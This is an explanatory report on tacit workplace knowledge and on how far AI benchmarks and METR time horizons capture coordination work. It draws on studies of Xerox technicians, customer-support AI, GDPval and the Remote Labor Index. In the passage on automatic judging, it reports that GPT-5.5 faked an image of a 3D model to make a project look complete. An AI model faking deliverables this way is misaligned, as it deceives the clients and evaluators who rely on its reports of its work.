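- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Cycling in traffic requires it, because riders need to know what drivers in that place expect of them.

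### What could an agent learn from complete records?

An agent that could read every document, chat and log in a workplace could probably learn much of its relational knowledge. With service records from thousands of copiers, it might have found that E053 crashes stopped after someone replaced a dicorotron. It could have sent that finding to every technician the same day, much faster than technicians could have spread it by telling stories over breakfast.

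What an agent could learn from the records depends on what they contain. If a technician had replaced several parts at once, the log would list them without indicating which one fixed the machine. Nobody logged the contents of the trash or the conversation at breakfast. In the laser laboratories, an agent could have found the pattern only if someone had photographed the wire or noted its length. Many offices now record far more of their conversation than the technicians did, so an agent would have more information there.

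In *Hivemind*, Sundaresan (2026) proposes a system in which employees' AI assistants can search each other's memories. In the paper's example, an employee having trouble with a login system receives the reasoning that a colleague recorded three months earlier, although the two have never discussed it. Sundaresan accepts that such a memory captures only the traces of know-how that surface while someone is working with an AI, so it can begin to approximate relational knowledge but not somatic or collective knowledge. The paper takes this limit from Collins's categories and does not test it. Sundaresan built a prototype but left measuring its benefits to future work.

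Somatic knowledge matters least for desk work. Even in the print shop, a sensor in the paper tray could have detected the problem that the operator noticed from a change in pitch. Collins attributes somatic limits to human bodies and brains, so machines need not share them.

Collective knowledge is a more serious obstacle. The accounting supervisor who promised payment on an incomplete file had to judge whether colleagues and the supplier would accept this. Old files might show that supervisors had done it before, but not whether it was still acceptable the week after a critical audit. People keep adjusting such norms as they work together, and the records may not reflect the changes until later.

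But language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people apply social norms and argue about them, so they know a great deal about how offices work in general. Collins's own experience also suggests that someone can learn a lot about a field through talk alone. After he had studied gravitational-wave physicists for about three decades, he and one of them answered the same technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to tell which answers were his. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins as the real physicist.

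He had never done the physics, but he had spent those years talking with people who could correct him, which is different from reading their files. An agent might pick up local norms in a similar way if people include it in their discussions, but it would have a harder time if it saw only finished documents.

### Two attempts to spread know-how

Xerox researchers first built an AI expert system to help technicians with diagnosis, but technicians who saw it in 1991 said it covered only common faults that everyone could already fix. According to *Communal knowledge sharing* (Whalen and Bobrow, 2011), technicians needed help with problems that no standard solution seemed to fit. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote and helped to check. Each tip described a problem, its cause and a solution.

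In a two-month trial in France, 40 technicians with an early version of Eureka had about 10% lower parts costs and 10% shorter service times than 40 similar technicians without it. Xerox eventually extended the system to all 25,000 of its technicians. The trial is useful evidence, but Eureka's developers reported the results, and matching similar technicians is weaker than assigning them at random.

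Cox objects that Eureka kept only the technical part of the stories and dropped the technicians' improvising together, the history of individual machines and what technicians knew about handling customers. Cox worked from published accounts, without direct knowledge of Xerox, and does not deny that the system saved the company money. The trial and the objection can both be right. The savings suggest that some of the knowledge was still useful in writing, but nobody measured the value of what the database omitted. Technicians also still valued talking to each other. One said that the best things Xerox had ever given them were Eureka and the two-way radios that let them talk between calls.

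*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a larger study set in customer support, found gains consistent with AI spreading skilled workers' unwritten practice. It used data from 5,172 people who answered technical questions by text chat for a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant had learned from past chats, including those of the best performers, and suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore.

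Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. With the assistant, people with two months' experience performed about as well as people with more than six months' experience without it. Less skilled workers also began to write more like the most skilled. Workers kept some of their improvement when the assistant was temporarily unavailable, so they had apparently learned from it.

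It is less clear how far this extends to coordination. Support chats are unusually good training material because the company stored whole conversations and could tell which had ended well. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which workers seldom saw but the system still had enough examples to learn from. The dicorotron fault was new when the technician met it, so a system would have had few or no examples of it. A person also judged the assistant's suggestions in each chat. The study is good evidence that AI can pass know-how from some workers to others, but it doesn't show that the AI could have done the job alone.

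### Will people hand over what they know?

Even when knowledge could be recorded, someone has to share it. In Sundaresan's reading of earlier research, most of it stays unshared for ordinary reasons, such as people being too busy or not knowing who would find it useful. But researchers have also found that employees deliberately hide knowledge from colleagues, partly because they are competing with them or feel they own it.

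The Xerox technicians also had reasons to be cautious. One stopped submitting ideas after the company published his suggestion under someone else's name. When Xerox France offered to pay for Eureka tips, the technicians helping to design the system worried that payment would encourage quantity over quality, and chose to have their names on the tips instead. In the United States, Xerox concluded that it could employ fewer technicians because the radios made them more efficient.

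Workers now face a similar choice with AI, because a company can package their methods as a "skill", a set of instructions and examples that lets an agent apply those methods without the workers. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, asked 61 professionals to handle a simulated task from their own field. Those in HR, for instance, dealt with an employee's private complaint about a manager. A language model then extracted reusable knowledge from their decisions, reasoning and conversations with two simulated coworkers. The researchers asked each participant whether they would share this knowledge with either human professionals or AI systems, chosen at random. When the recipients were human, 96.8% agreed, compared with 76.7% when they were AI systems.

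Those percentages represent 30 of 31 people and 23 of 30, so a few different decisions would have changed the result. The participants were also sharing about an hour's work on an invented case, and people whose jobs depend on the methods they are asked to share might be more reluctant. Five people in the AI group mentioned the fear of being replaced, compared with one in the human group. The AI group also said more strongly that credit, and the ability to correct or withdraw their contributions, would make them more willing to share.

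Still, three-quarters of the AI group agreed without any of these protections. Employers may also collect such material without relying on volunteers. Song and colleagues mention the backlash among Meta's employees when the company began collecting data on their work activity to train AI.

Participants were less willing to share conversations than finished output. Among those who agreed to AI reuse, 65% released their conversations with coworkers and 87% released their finished output. The figures for sharing with people were almost the same, at 63% and 87%, so participants seem to have been more reluctant about sharing conversations than about AI. Some considered conversations too personal or easy to take out of context. The groups are too small for precise estimates, but if the pattern holds, a company that relies on voluntary sharing will collect more finished work than discussion, where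 much of the coordination takes place.

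## How much coordination work do current benchmarks contain?

Benchmark designers who want realistic tasks also tend to collect finished work, such as a report or a design that a professional once delivered. In 2026, two research groups found that the resulting tests contain very little work with other people. Barres and colleagues, who devised the service-date example, looked for organizational difficulty in 522 prominent AI benchmarks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared agent benchmarks with what people do in American jobs.

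### Six dimensions of organizational work

Barres and colleagues took six dimensions from research on organizations. The table applies each one to the service-date case and gives the number of benchmarks whose designers claimed to include it. The last column covers a separate set of benchmarks that the researchers chose for their organizational or game content.

| Dimension | What it covers | In the service-date case | Prominent benchmarks (of 522) | Organizational or game-based (of 523) |
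|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | Whether the task depends on other people's activities, or theirs on it | Payroll cannot update its records until it has the date | 19 (4%) | 165 (32%) |
| Information structure | Who holds the knowledge, whether sources conflict, whether anyone has written it down | The handbook and the merger agreement conflict, and only a former clerk knows about the miscoded leave | 66 (13%) | 272 (52%) |
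| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or override | Someone else may have to rule that the agreement overrides the handbook | 27 (5%) | 86 (16%) |
| Temporal structure | When things must happen, and in what order | The consultant takes two days to reply and payroll closes on Friday | 34 (7%) | 176 (34%) |
| Incentive structure | Whether people want different outcomes, and what they stand to gain or lose | The employee may want an earlier date than the employer does | 44 (8%) | 194 (37%) |
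| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | The lawyers might amend the agreement that week | 45 (9%) | 179 (34%) |

Barres and colleagues drew the 522 prominent benchmarks from three sources. They took all 106 benchmarks listed in two public indices maintained by Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. From six leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2026, they took the 321 benchmark papers that had earned an oral or spotlight presentation or an award. They also took 166 benchmarks that at least two of five large AI developers had reported when releasing their main models. Some benchmarks appeared in more than one source, so these counts add up to more than 522.

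They then had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the paper about each benchmark and look for three levels of evidence. A dimension counted as mentioned if it came up anywhere in the paper, for instance in a remark that real HR staff need approvals. It counted as claimed if the designers stated that it was part of the tasks, the environment or the scoring, for instance if the agent had to get the lawyer's permission to read the clause. It counted as measured if it had a separate result, such as how often agents read the clause without permission. The model had to support every positive answer with a quotation, and the researchers discarded any answer whose quotation they could not find in the paper.

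### What the benchmarks include

Designers mentioned at least one dimension for 312 of the benchmarks (60%), claimed at least one for 118 (23%) and measured at least one for 81 (16%). Many designers evidently know about these conditions but don't build them into their tests. About half of those who claimed a dimension claimed only one.

The claims are also narrower than the labels suggest. Information structure was the most common dimension, with 66 benchmarks. In 25 of them the difficulty was contradictory sources, and in another 16 the agent had to question a simulated user. Tacit knowledge appeared in two. Colleagues held the knowledge in only four, so very few of these benchmarks could include anyone like the former payroll clerk.

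All 27 benchmarks with an authority structure relied on formal authority, most often a written policy the agent had to follow. None included what organization theorists call real authority, effective control that comes partly from knowing more than the person formally in charge. Barres and colleagues found one benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, in which a simulated manager posts purchasing limits and exceptions to them. Only two of the 19 benchmarks with task interdependence involved colleagues in an organization: TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, and SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs. Only three of the 34 benchmarks with a temporal structure required the agent to wait for someone else.

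A benchmark can also include a condition without scoring how the agent handles it. An agent might find the right service date by reading the confidential clause without permission, and a rule that checked only the date would give it full marks. Designers made 235 claims, with each dimension of each benchmark counted separately. For 88 of these (37%), the paper stated that the scoring checked the corresponding outcome. For incentives, this was true of only four of the 44 claims. Barres and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory because papers often leave out scoring details.

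The share of benchmarks that claim to test any dimension of coordination work has grown from one of 49 before 2023 to 42 of 129 (33%) in the first ten months of 2026. Part of the increase comes from the indices, whose recent versions emphasize tests of agents.

### Tests with more coordination exist

For comparison, Barres and colleagues examined 523 benchmark papers from the same conferences whose titles and abstracts suggested organizational or game content. They included games because players, like colleagues, have their own interests. In this set, 402 benchmarks (77%) claimed at least one dimension. The researchers selected for such content, so a high figure is expected, but it does mean that designers know how to build these tests. Few of the tests are prominent, and only 48 benchmarks appear in both sets.

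Much of this content would do little to help someone choose an agent for office work. In 108 of the 165 benchmarks with task interdependence, the interdependence came from other players or agents in a game, and in seven it came from colleagues. Only two of the 135 purely game-based benchmarks had an authority structure. Colleagues or other members of an organization held the necessary knowledge in 19 of the 272 benchmarks with an information structure.

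### How reliable are the counts?

The 23% is a share of all prominent benchmarks, including those in which a model only answers questions, such as mathematics problems, and has no reason to deal with a manager. The share among agent benchmarks is probably higher, but Barres and colleagues don't report it separately.

The method could also undercount or overcount coordination work. Because the language model read the papers and not the tasks, it would have missed an approval step that the designers built but never described. But designers have a reason to advertise realism, so a paper may describe complications that few of the tasks contain.

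When the researchers repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94% of the claim tags. If that figure counts every yes-or-no answer, it is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because answering "no" every time would have matched about 92% of the model's answers for the 522 prominent benchmarks. The researchers read some of the output while refining their definitions but report no rate of agreement with human coders.

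Barres works at Mercor, which could profit from a gap in existing tests, and is the first author of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that the paper uses as an example of good coverage. The paper discloses this, and the researchers published their definitions and prompts, so others can repeat the coding.

These problems make the 23% a rough figure, but they matter less for the finding about colleagues. Even if the model missed three of every four benchmarks in which colleagues hold the knowledge, the true number would be 16 out of 522.

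### Real professional work, done alone

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks that draw on real professional work, don't claim to cover any of the six dimensions. Both are serious attempts to test economically useful work, and people often cite them as evidence about jobs.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI developed from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. These professionals, who had 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on things they had produced at work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Each has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product. Other experts in the occupation compare this product with the agent's without knowing which came from a person.

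In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The agent gets the client's request and a price spreadsheet, and can look up the relevant standards on the web. In a real company, the account manager might also have to ask the warehouse about stock or get approval for a discount. Patwardhan and colleagues say the benchmark excludes tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people.

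At release, the best model matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports a top score of 74% in February 2026, by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Newer models have probably passed that.

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on requests shortened to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. With the shorter requests, it had to do some of the setup that is normally done for the agent. But most of the missing information was still in the files or could be inferred, so GPT-5 never had to get anything from another person.

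The GDPval score also leaves out the work of checking what the agent delivers. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task in the public set and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster than the expert, or in roughly four and a half minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated the time needed if an expert reviewed GPT-5's work and redid the task whenever it was not better than the human version, which happened 61% of the time:

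4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times faster than having the expert do the task alone. Even if GPT-5 had won every comparison, the 109 minutes of review would have limited the speedup to about 3.6 times. The estimate somewhat understates the speedup because it treats ties as failures and ignores the time that colleagues spend reviewing human work. Still, nearly all of the 360 minutes go to reviewing and correcting, which the benchmark score doesn't measure.

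*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses larger projects. Most of the 240 are past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural drawings, product designs and data analysis, and took the original professionals 29 hours on average. The agent receives the brief and the input files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

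For one project, the agent has to redesign a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone and supply a 3D model and realistic images. A freelancer could send the client a draft and ask about the setting, but the agent's instructions are "Do not ask any questions." Mazeika and colleagues also excluded types of work that require a team or contact with the client, such as project management and tutoring. They acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people at this excluded work.

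The Center for AI Safety developed the benchmark with the data company Scale AI. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported in July that the top score had risen to 16.1%. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* currently lists it as 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. The published results do not yet cover the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in the autumn.

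The Remote Labor Index projects involve so little coordination that poor coordination cannot explain the low score. In the original evaluation, agents often submitted files that were incomplete, corrupted or below professional quality. Neither a high score on GDPval nor a low one on the Remote Labor Index therefore shows whether an agent could find the right person to ask.

Brand and Burnham reached a similar view of both benchmarks in a review published by Epoch AI. In both, an agent gets one instruction, works alone and hands in one set of files, with no company policy or strategy to consider. They considered this setup more realistic for freelancers, whose projects naturally come with less context, than for office staff.

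Brand and Burnham also examined APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor with tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its designers put duplicate files and unrelated, half-finished projects in the agent's folders. The agent therefore has to search for what it needs, as an employee would, but everything it needs is in the folders. They concluded that near-perfect scores on all three benchmarks would change these jobs considerably without replacing them, because people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

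### How a benchmark collection can cover 85% of skills

Wang and colleagues started from the labor market instead of organization theory. They sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks and had GPT-5 match each sampled task to entries in O\*NET. Some entries described fields of work, such as law or management, and others described 41 general work activities, which they call skills. The four groups of skills are taking in information, mental processes, producing output and interacting with others.

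The benchmarks together covered 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%), but Wang and colleagues found that interaction with others received minimal coverage. Both results can be true because a skill counts as covered as soon as one task matches it. A collection of 10,000 tasks would also cover 35 skills if 9,966 tasks involved getting information and 34 other skills had one task each.

Benchmark tasks cluster around getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues weighted the number of workers in each occupation by each skill's importance there, and estimated that getting information accounts for 3.1% of employment and working with computers for 2.4%. The benchmarks' coverage of fields is just as uneven. Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but employ 7.6% of American workers, while management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples even though 88% of its work is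 digital.

A task can match a skill without requiring the agent to exercise it realistically. An agent that drafts a meeting schedule from a list of free times might get credit for coordinating, although nobody in the test can object to the schedule. GDPval covered 24 of the 41 skills, the most of any of the 43 benchmarks, even though it excludes communication between people. Human annotators agreed with about nine in ten of GPT-5's matches, but they were checking whether a task was relevant to a skill. Wang and colleagues warn that relevance to a kind of work does not make a task representative of it.

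Part of the problem is O\*NET, whose entries describe tasks in isolation and are sometimes very general. Mazeika and colleagues decided against using it to measure the breadth of the Remote Labor Index because even O\*NET's detailed activities include items such as "Read materials to determine needed actions," which almost any office task would match.

Wang and colleagues had similar trouble measuring task complexity. In the theory they used, complexity has three parts: the number of steps, how much the steps depend on each other, and how much the work changes as it is done. They counted only the steps, because task descriptions seldom give enough information to estimate the other two. Their study therefore supports the claim that benchmarks seldom test interaction, but it cannot show how hard the interaction is when they do.

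Wang and colleagues' results agree with those of Barres and colleagues, which lends both studies some support because the two groups used different categories. But the studies are not fully independent, since they share several benchmarks, including GDPval and TheAgentCompany, and both groups used language models to label descriptions. Wang and a senior colleague, Graham Neubig, also helped create TheAgentCompany, so they too had worked on the kind of test they recommend.

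### Why designers leave coordination out

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern mostly to convenience. Designers favor work that they can describe in a clear instruction and score easily. A program can test an agent's code, but scoring a request for approval is much harder. The HR employee's writing to the consultant twice in one day may be sensible persistence or a nuisance, depending on the deadline and the consultant.

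Automatic scoring is unreliable even for finished files. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about the overall success rate of four earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%, and it gave another new model more than double the score people had given it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and the judge could have detected this only by opening the model in the right software. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A judge of coordination would also have to assess messages and their timing, and there is little reason to expect this to be easier.

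Human judges are more reliable but expensive. Experts took over an hour on average to make each GDPval comparison, and they were only reading finished work. Simulated colleagues are far cheaper than real people, whom the designers would have to pay for the full length of each test, and again for every new model.

Designers also want a test to stay the same between runs so that they can compare this year's models with last year's. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involved a client's live services, as well as work such as search-engine optimization, whose results take time to appear. Many GDPval tasks require web research, which depends on pages the designers don't control, and by February 2026 Brand and Burnham had found two public tasks with links that no longer worked. About 5% of the tasks also assumed a date that had since passed. One required a forecast of the energy market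 in the first half of 2025, but a newer model could look up what happened. If a test included colleagues whose answers varied between runs, its results would be even harder to compare.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. Coordination is recorded in emails, personnel files and contracts, which companies rarely want to publish. GDPval excludes tasks that need personally identifiable information, and Mazeika and colleagues dropped most legal work for the same reason. A benchmark designer could invent such records but would need to know what belongs in them.

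Quality control removes much of the coordination work that remains. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers screen tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses real problem reports from open-source projects. It removed reports that were too vague and tasks whose automatic tests might reject a correct solution, then released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. Removing the vague reports made the scores fairer, because an agent that cannot ask questions has to guess. But developers receive vague reports all the time, and part of their job is to ask the writer what happened.

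GDPval's reviewers likewise confirmed that another member of the occupation could complete each task with the material provided. When a freelancer's project for the Remote Labor Index was unclear or incomplete, Mazeika and colleagues asked the freelancer for clarification or missing files and added these before giving the project to any agent. The agents might not have needed such complete instructions if they could have contacted the freelancers themselves, but then someone would have had to be available to answer whenever a new model was tested.

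## What does a time horizon say about a working day?

METR's time horizon converts a model's results on tests of this kind into hours of human work. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day's work, for reasons that follow from how the horizon is calculated.

### How METR calculates it

The original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Another takes just under an hour and involves writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules shown only through examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run about 30 times faster.

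The researchers then timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person took one hour and another took four, the length is two hours, the square root of one times four. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no human times for them.

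Next, they ran each model about eight times on every task. A program scored the attempts, and a score counted as a success if it reached a level chosen to represent human performance. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

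GPT-5 can serve as an example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the two horizons together give β:

β = ln 4 ÷ ln(137 ÷ 25) = 1.386 ÷ 1.701 ≈ 0.815

With these values, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. The gap between its two horizons is typical. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

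The curve also doesn't show how widely success rates vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager deciding whether to delegate a two-hour task would therefore find it more useful to know which of these groups the task resembles than to know the model's time horizon.

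Many employers would want much higher reliability than 80%. Putting 99% into the same formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute, but that figure means little because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and METR has too few tasks to check it at the extremes. One of the study's main authors estimated in a note for METR that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty.

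### The latest horizons

Kwa and colleagues estimate a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (2025). By the end of 2025, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

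The intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks that the models failed. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals (METR, 2026). But this set was nearly saturated within weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, says that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured.

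METR added much longer tasks in November in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This figure is probably less precise than the earlier ones because METR estimated how long people would need for the added tasks, but it leaves little doubt that horizons have grown well beyond a working day.

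### Eight hours for whom?

A work-week horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take people. It does not mean the model works unattended for a week, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also says an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or remote contractor could do in eight hours than to a professional's ordinary day. The people it timed knew little or nothing about each task beforehand.

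Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with maintainers, the people who look after the code, on a small set of pull requests (proposed code changes) from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

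METR attributes this kind of advantage to context, such as earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the code. Some of that context comes from coordination. A maintainer who was in the meeting where the team chose a database doesn't have to work out later why the code avoids certain features. But much of it comes from having read the code before, and an agent can read code very quickly. The ratio, which comes from one small organization, therefore combines knowledge an agent could get from files with knowledge it would have to get from people.

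Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as a milestone partly because new employees often finish learning the job and start to produce value after about a month. A model that could handle a month-long task might be able to acquire context as they do. But employees learn partly by asking colleagues, and the tasks in the study had no colleagues to ask. The note for METR raises the same difficulty about a model with a three-year horizon, which might match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or might be able to do that person's job with no help. Because METR's tasks included no extended exchanges with a human, the note concludes that this question has no right answer.

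METR also counts work as a single task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many working days are more like this than like a single eight-hour task. If an employee handles 16 unrelated half-hour requests in a day, a model with a time horizon far below eight hours could do a good part of the work. At 80% success, it would complete about 13 of the requests. Someone would have to find the three failures, decide which requests come first, and work out who needs to know the results.

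Human working time can also be much shorter than elapsed time. In the service-date case, an HR employee with all the documents in a folder might need an hour to read them and calculate the date. A model with a work-week horizon should be able to do this easily. A time horizon would count only that hour, although the real job took most of a week.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. According to its note, horizons on tasks that involved operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour software horizon would have had a horizon of one to three minutes on screen-based tasks. Models have improved since then, but a single horizon still cannot describe a day that mixes programming with filling in forms on old office software.

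### What happened on messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues knew their tasks were tidier than most real work. They drew up 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources, a new situation and an environment that changes during the task. They scored every task that took people at least a minute on these factors, then compared models' results on messier and tidier tasks.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" found that models did worse on messier tasks, even after controlling for task length. But models had improved at about the same rate on messier and less messy tasks, with no sign that progress on the messier ones was leveling off. Together, these results suggest that messiness delays success without preventing it. For instance, if the horizon on messy tasks were a quarter of the horizon on clean ones and both doubled every seven months, models would reach any given task length on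 messy tasks 14 months later than on clean ones.

This is encouraging for anyone who expects agents to learn to handle organizations, but it covers a narrow range of conditions. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article by Witkin, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, including that none of the tasks involved interacting with other agents. Few had tight resource limits or punished a single mistake, and most took place in environments that changed only when the agent acted. Even the messier half of the tasks was therefore mostly tidy compared with the work of an HR department. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the mix of tasks needed to automate software engineers' jobs.

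Messiness scores also cannot isolate coordination, because people working alone face messy problems too. The records of failed attempts are more relevant here. In those the researchers read, agents seemed to struggle when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information that nobody had given them, as they would have to do to find the payroll clerk. But the researchers read only 63 records, and the attempts were by GPT-4 and o1, which are now old models.

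Witkin argues that METR should have made performance on the messier tasks its main result, because no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half. That would have given readers a less optimistic picture in early 2025. But the 30% figure is weak evidence about current models, since the newest model in the original study was o3.

### When maintainers review code that passes the tests

Automatic scoring is one of the differences METR lists, and its effect is easier to study because people can review the same work. In a 2025 follow-up, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. METR published another comparison in March 2026, using open-source problems from SWE-bench. Maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's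 conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

Breaking a convention is partly a failure of coordination. Contributors to a project agree on how to name things, where to put new code and how to explain a change so that many people can work on it without constantly consulting each other. Code that breaks these conventions runs the same, so it still passes automatic tests, but the next person to edit it has more to work out. Missing documentation does similar harm. An agent can learn some conventions by reading, because they are written down or visible in the surrounding code. Others are reviewers' unwritten expectations, which are relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense.

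Code quality is more mixed. A needlessly slow function is a technical defect no matter who reads it, but whether a solution is too complicated depends partly on who will maintain it. Since one solution can have several of these faults, the share of solutions that maintainers rejected doesn't measure coordination failures.

The rejections would still make a large difference to a time horizon. Suppose reviewers rejected half of all passing solutions at every task length. GPT-5, which passes the tests on 80% of 25-minute tasks, would produce an acceptable change on only 40% of them. Its acceptance rate could never rise above 50%, however short the task, so it would have no 50% horizon. This only illustrates how much the horizon depends on the definition of success, because reviewers probably object less to very short changes and the 50% rejection rate comes from a different set of tasks and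 models.

When maintainers reject a person's code, they often leave comments, and the contributor usually revises it. An agent that responds well to such comments would get more of its work accepted than these results suggest. But the reviewers would then be doing some of the coordination work, and METR's measure doesn't count their time.

### Disputes about the graph

Witkin would discard the graph, mainly because of how METR measured human times. METR recruited people largely through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per task. It offered bonuses for success and for being fastest, but it paid by the hour, so many participants could have earned more by working slowly. Witkin also cites METR's review of 50 recordings, in which people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes,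 reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between 25% and 75% of the time.

All of this would make the human times, and therefore the time horizons, too long. Witkin adds that models may have seen some answers in training. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, had public solutions.

METR did not comment on Witkin's article, but it addresses several of the same issues in its note. It accepts that any particular model's horizon is imprecise and that different ways of handling human times could change it by more than 25%. It defends the long-run doubling time of six or seven months on the grounds that the tasks ranged in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in human times would have little effect on the slope. Witkin's reply to this kind of defense is that the errors may not be uniform.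 If using experts would reduce the times for long tasks much more than for short ones, the real growth would be slower. METR's note includes a similar worry from Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, that most of the longer tasks lack measured times, which could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested some of these objections by recalculating the results with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so not every flaw makes the models look better than they are. The analysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger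 people to harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate, and the METR note's author doesn't know why.

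The defense of the slope is reasonably strong, but it helps forecasters more than employers. Employers want to know what a model can do now, which depends on the level of the horizon, and METR and its critics agree that the level is imprecise.

### Closer to real jobs

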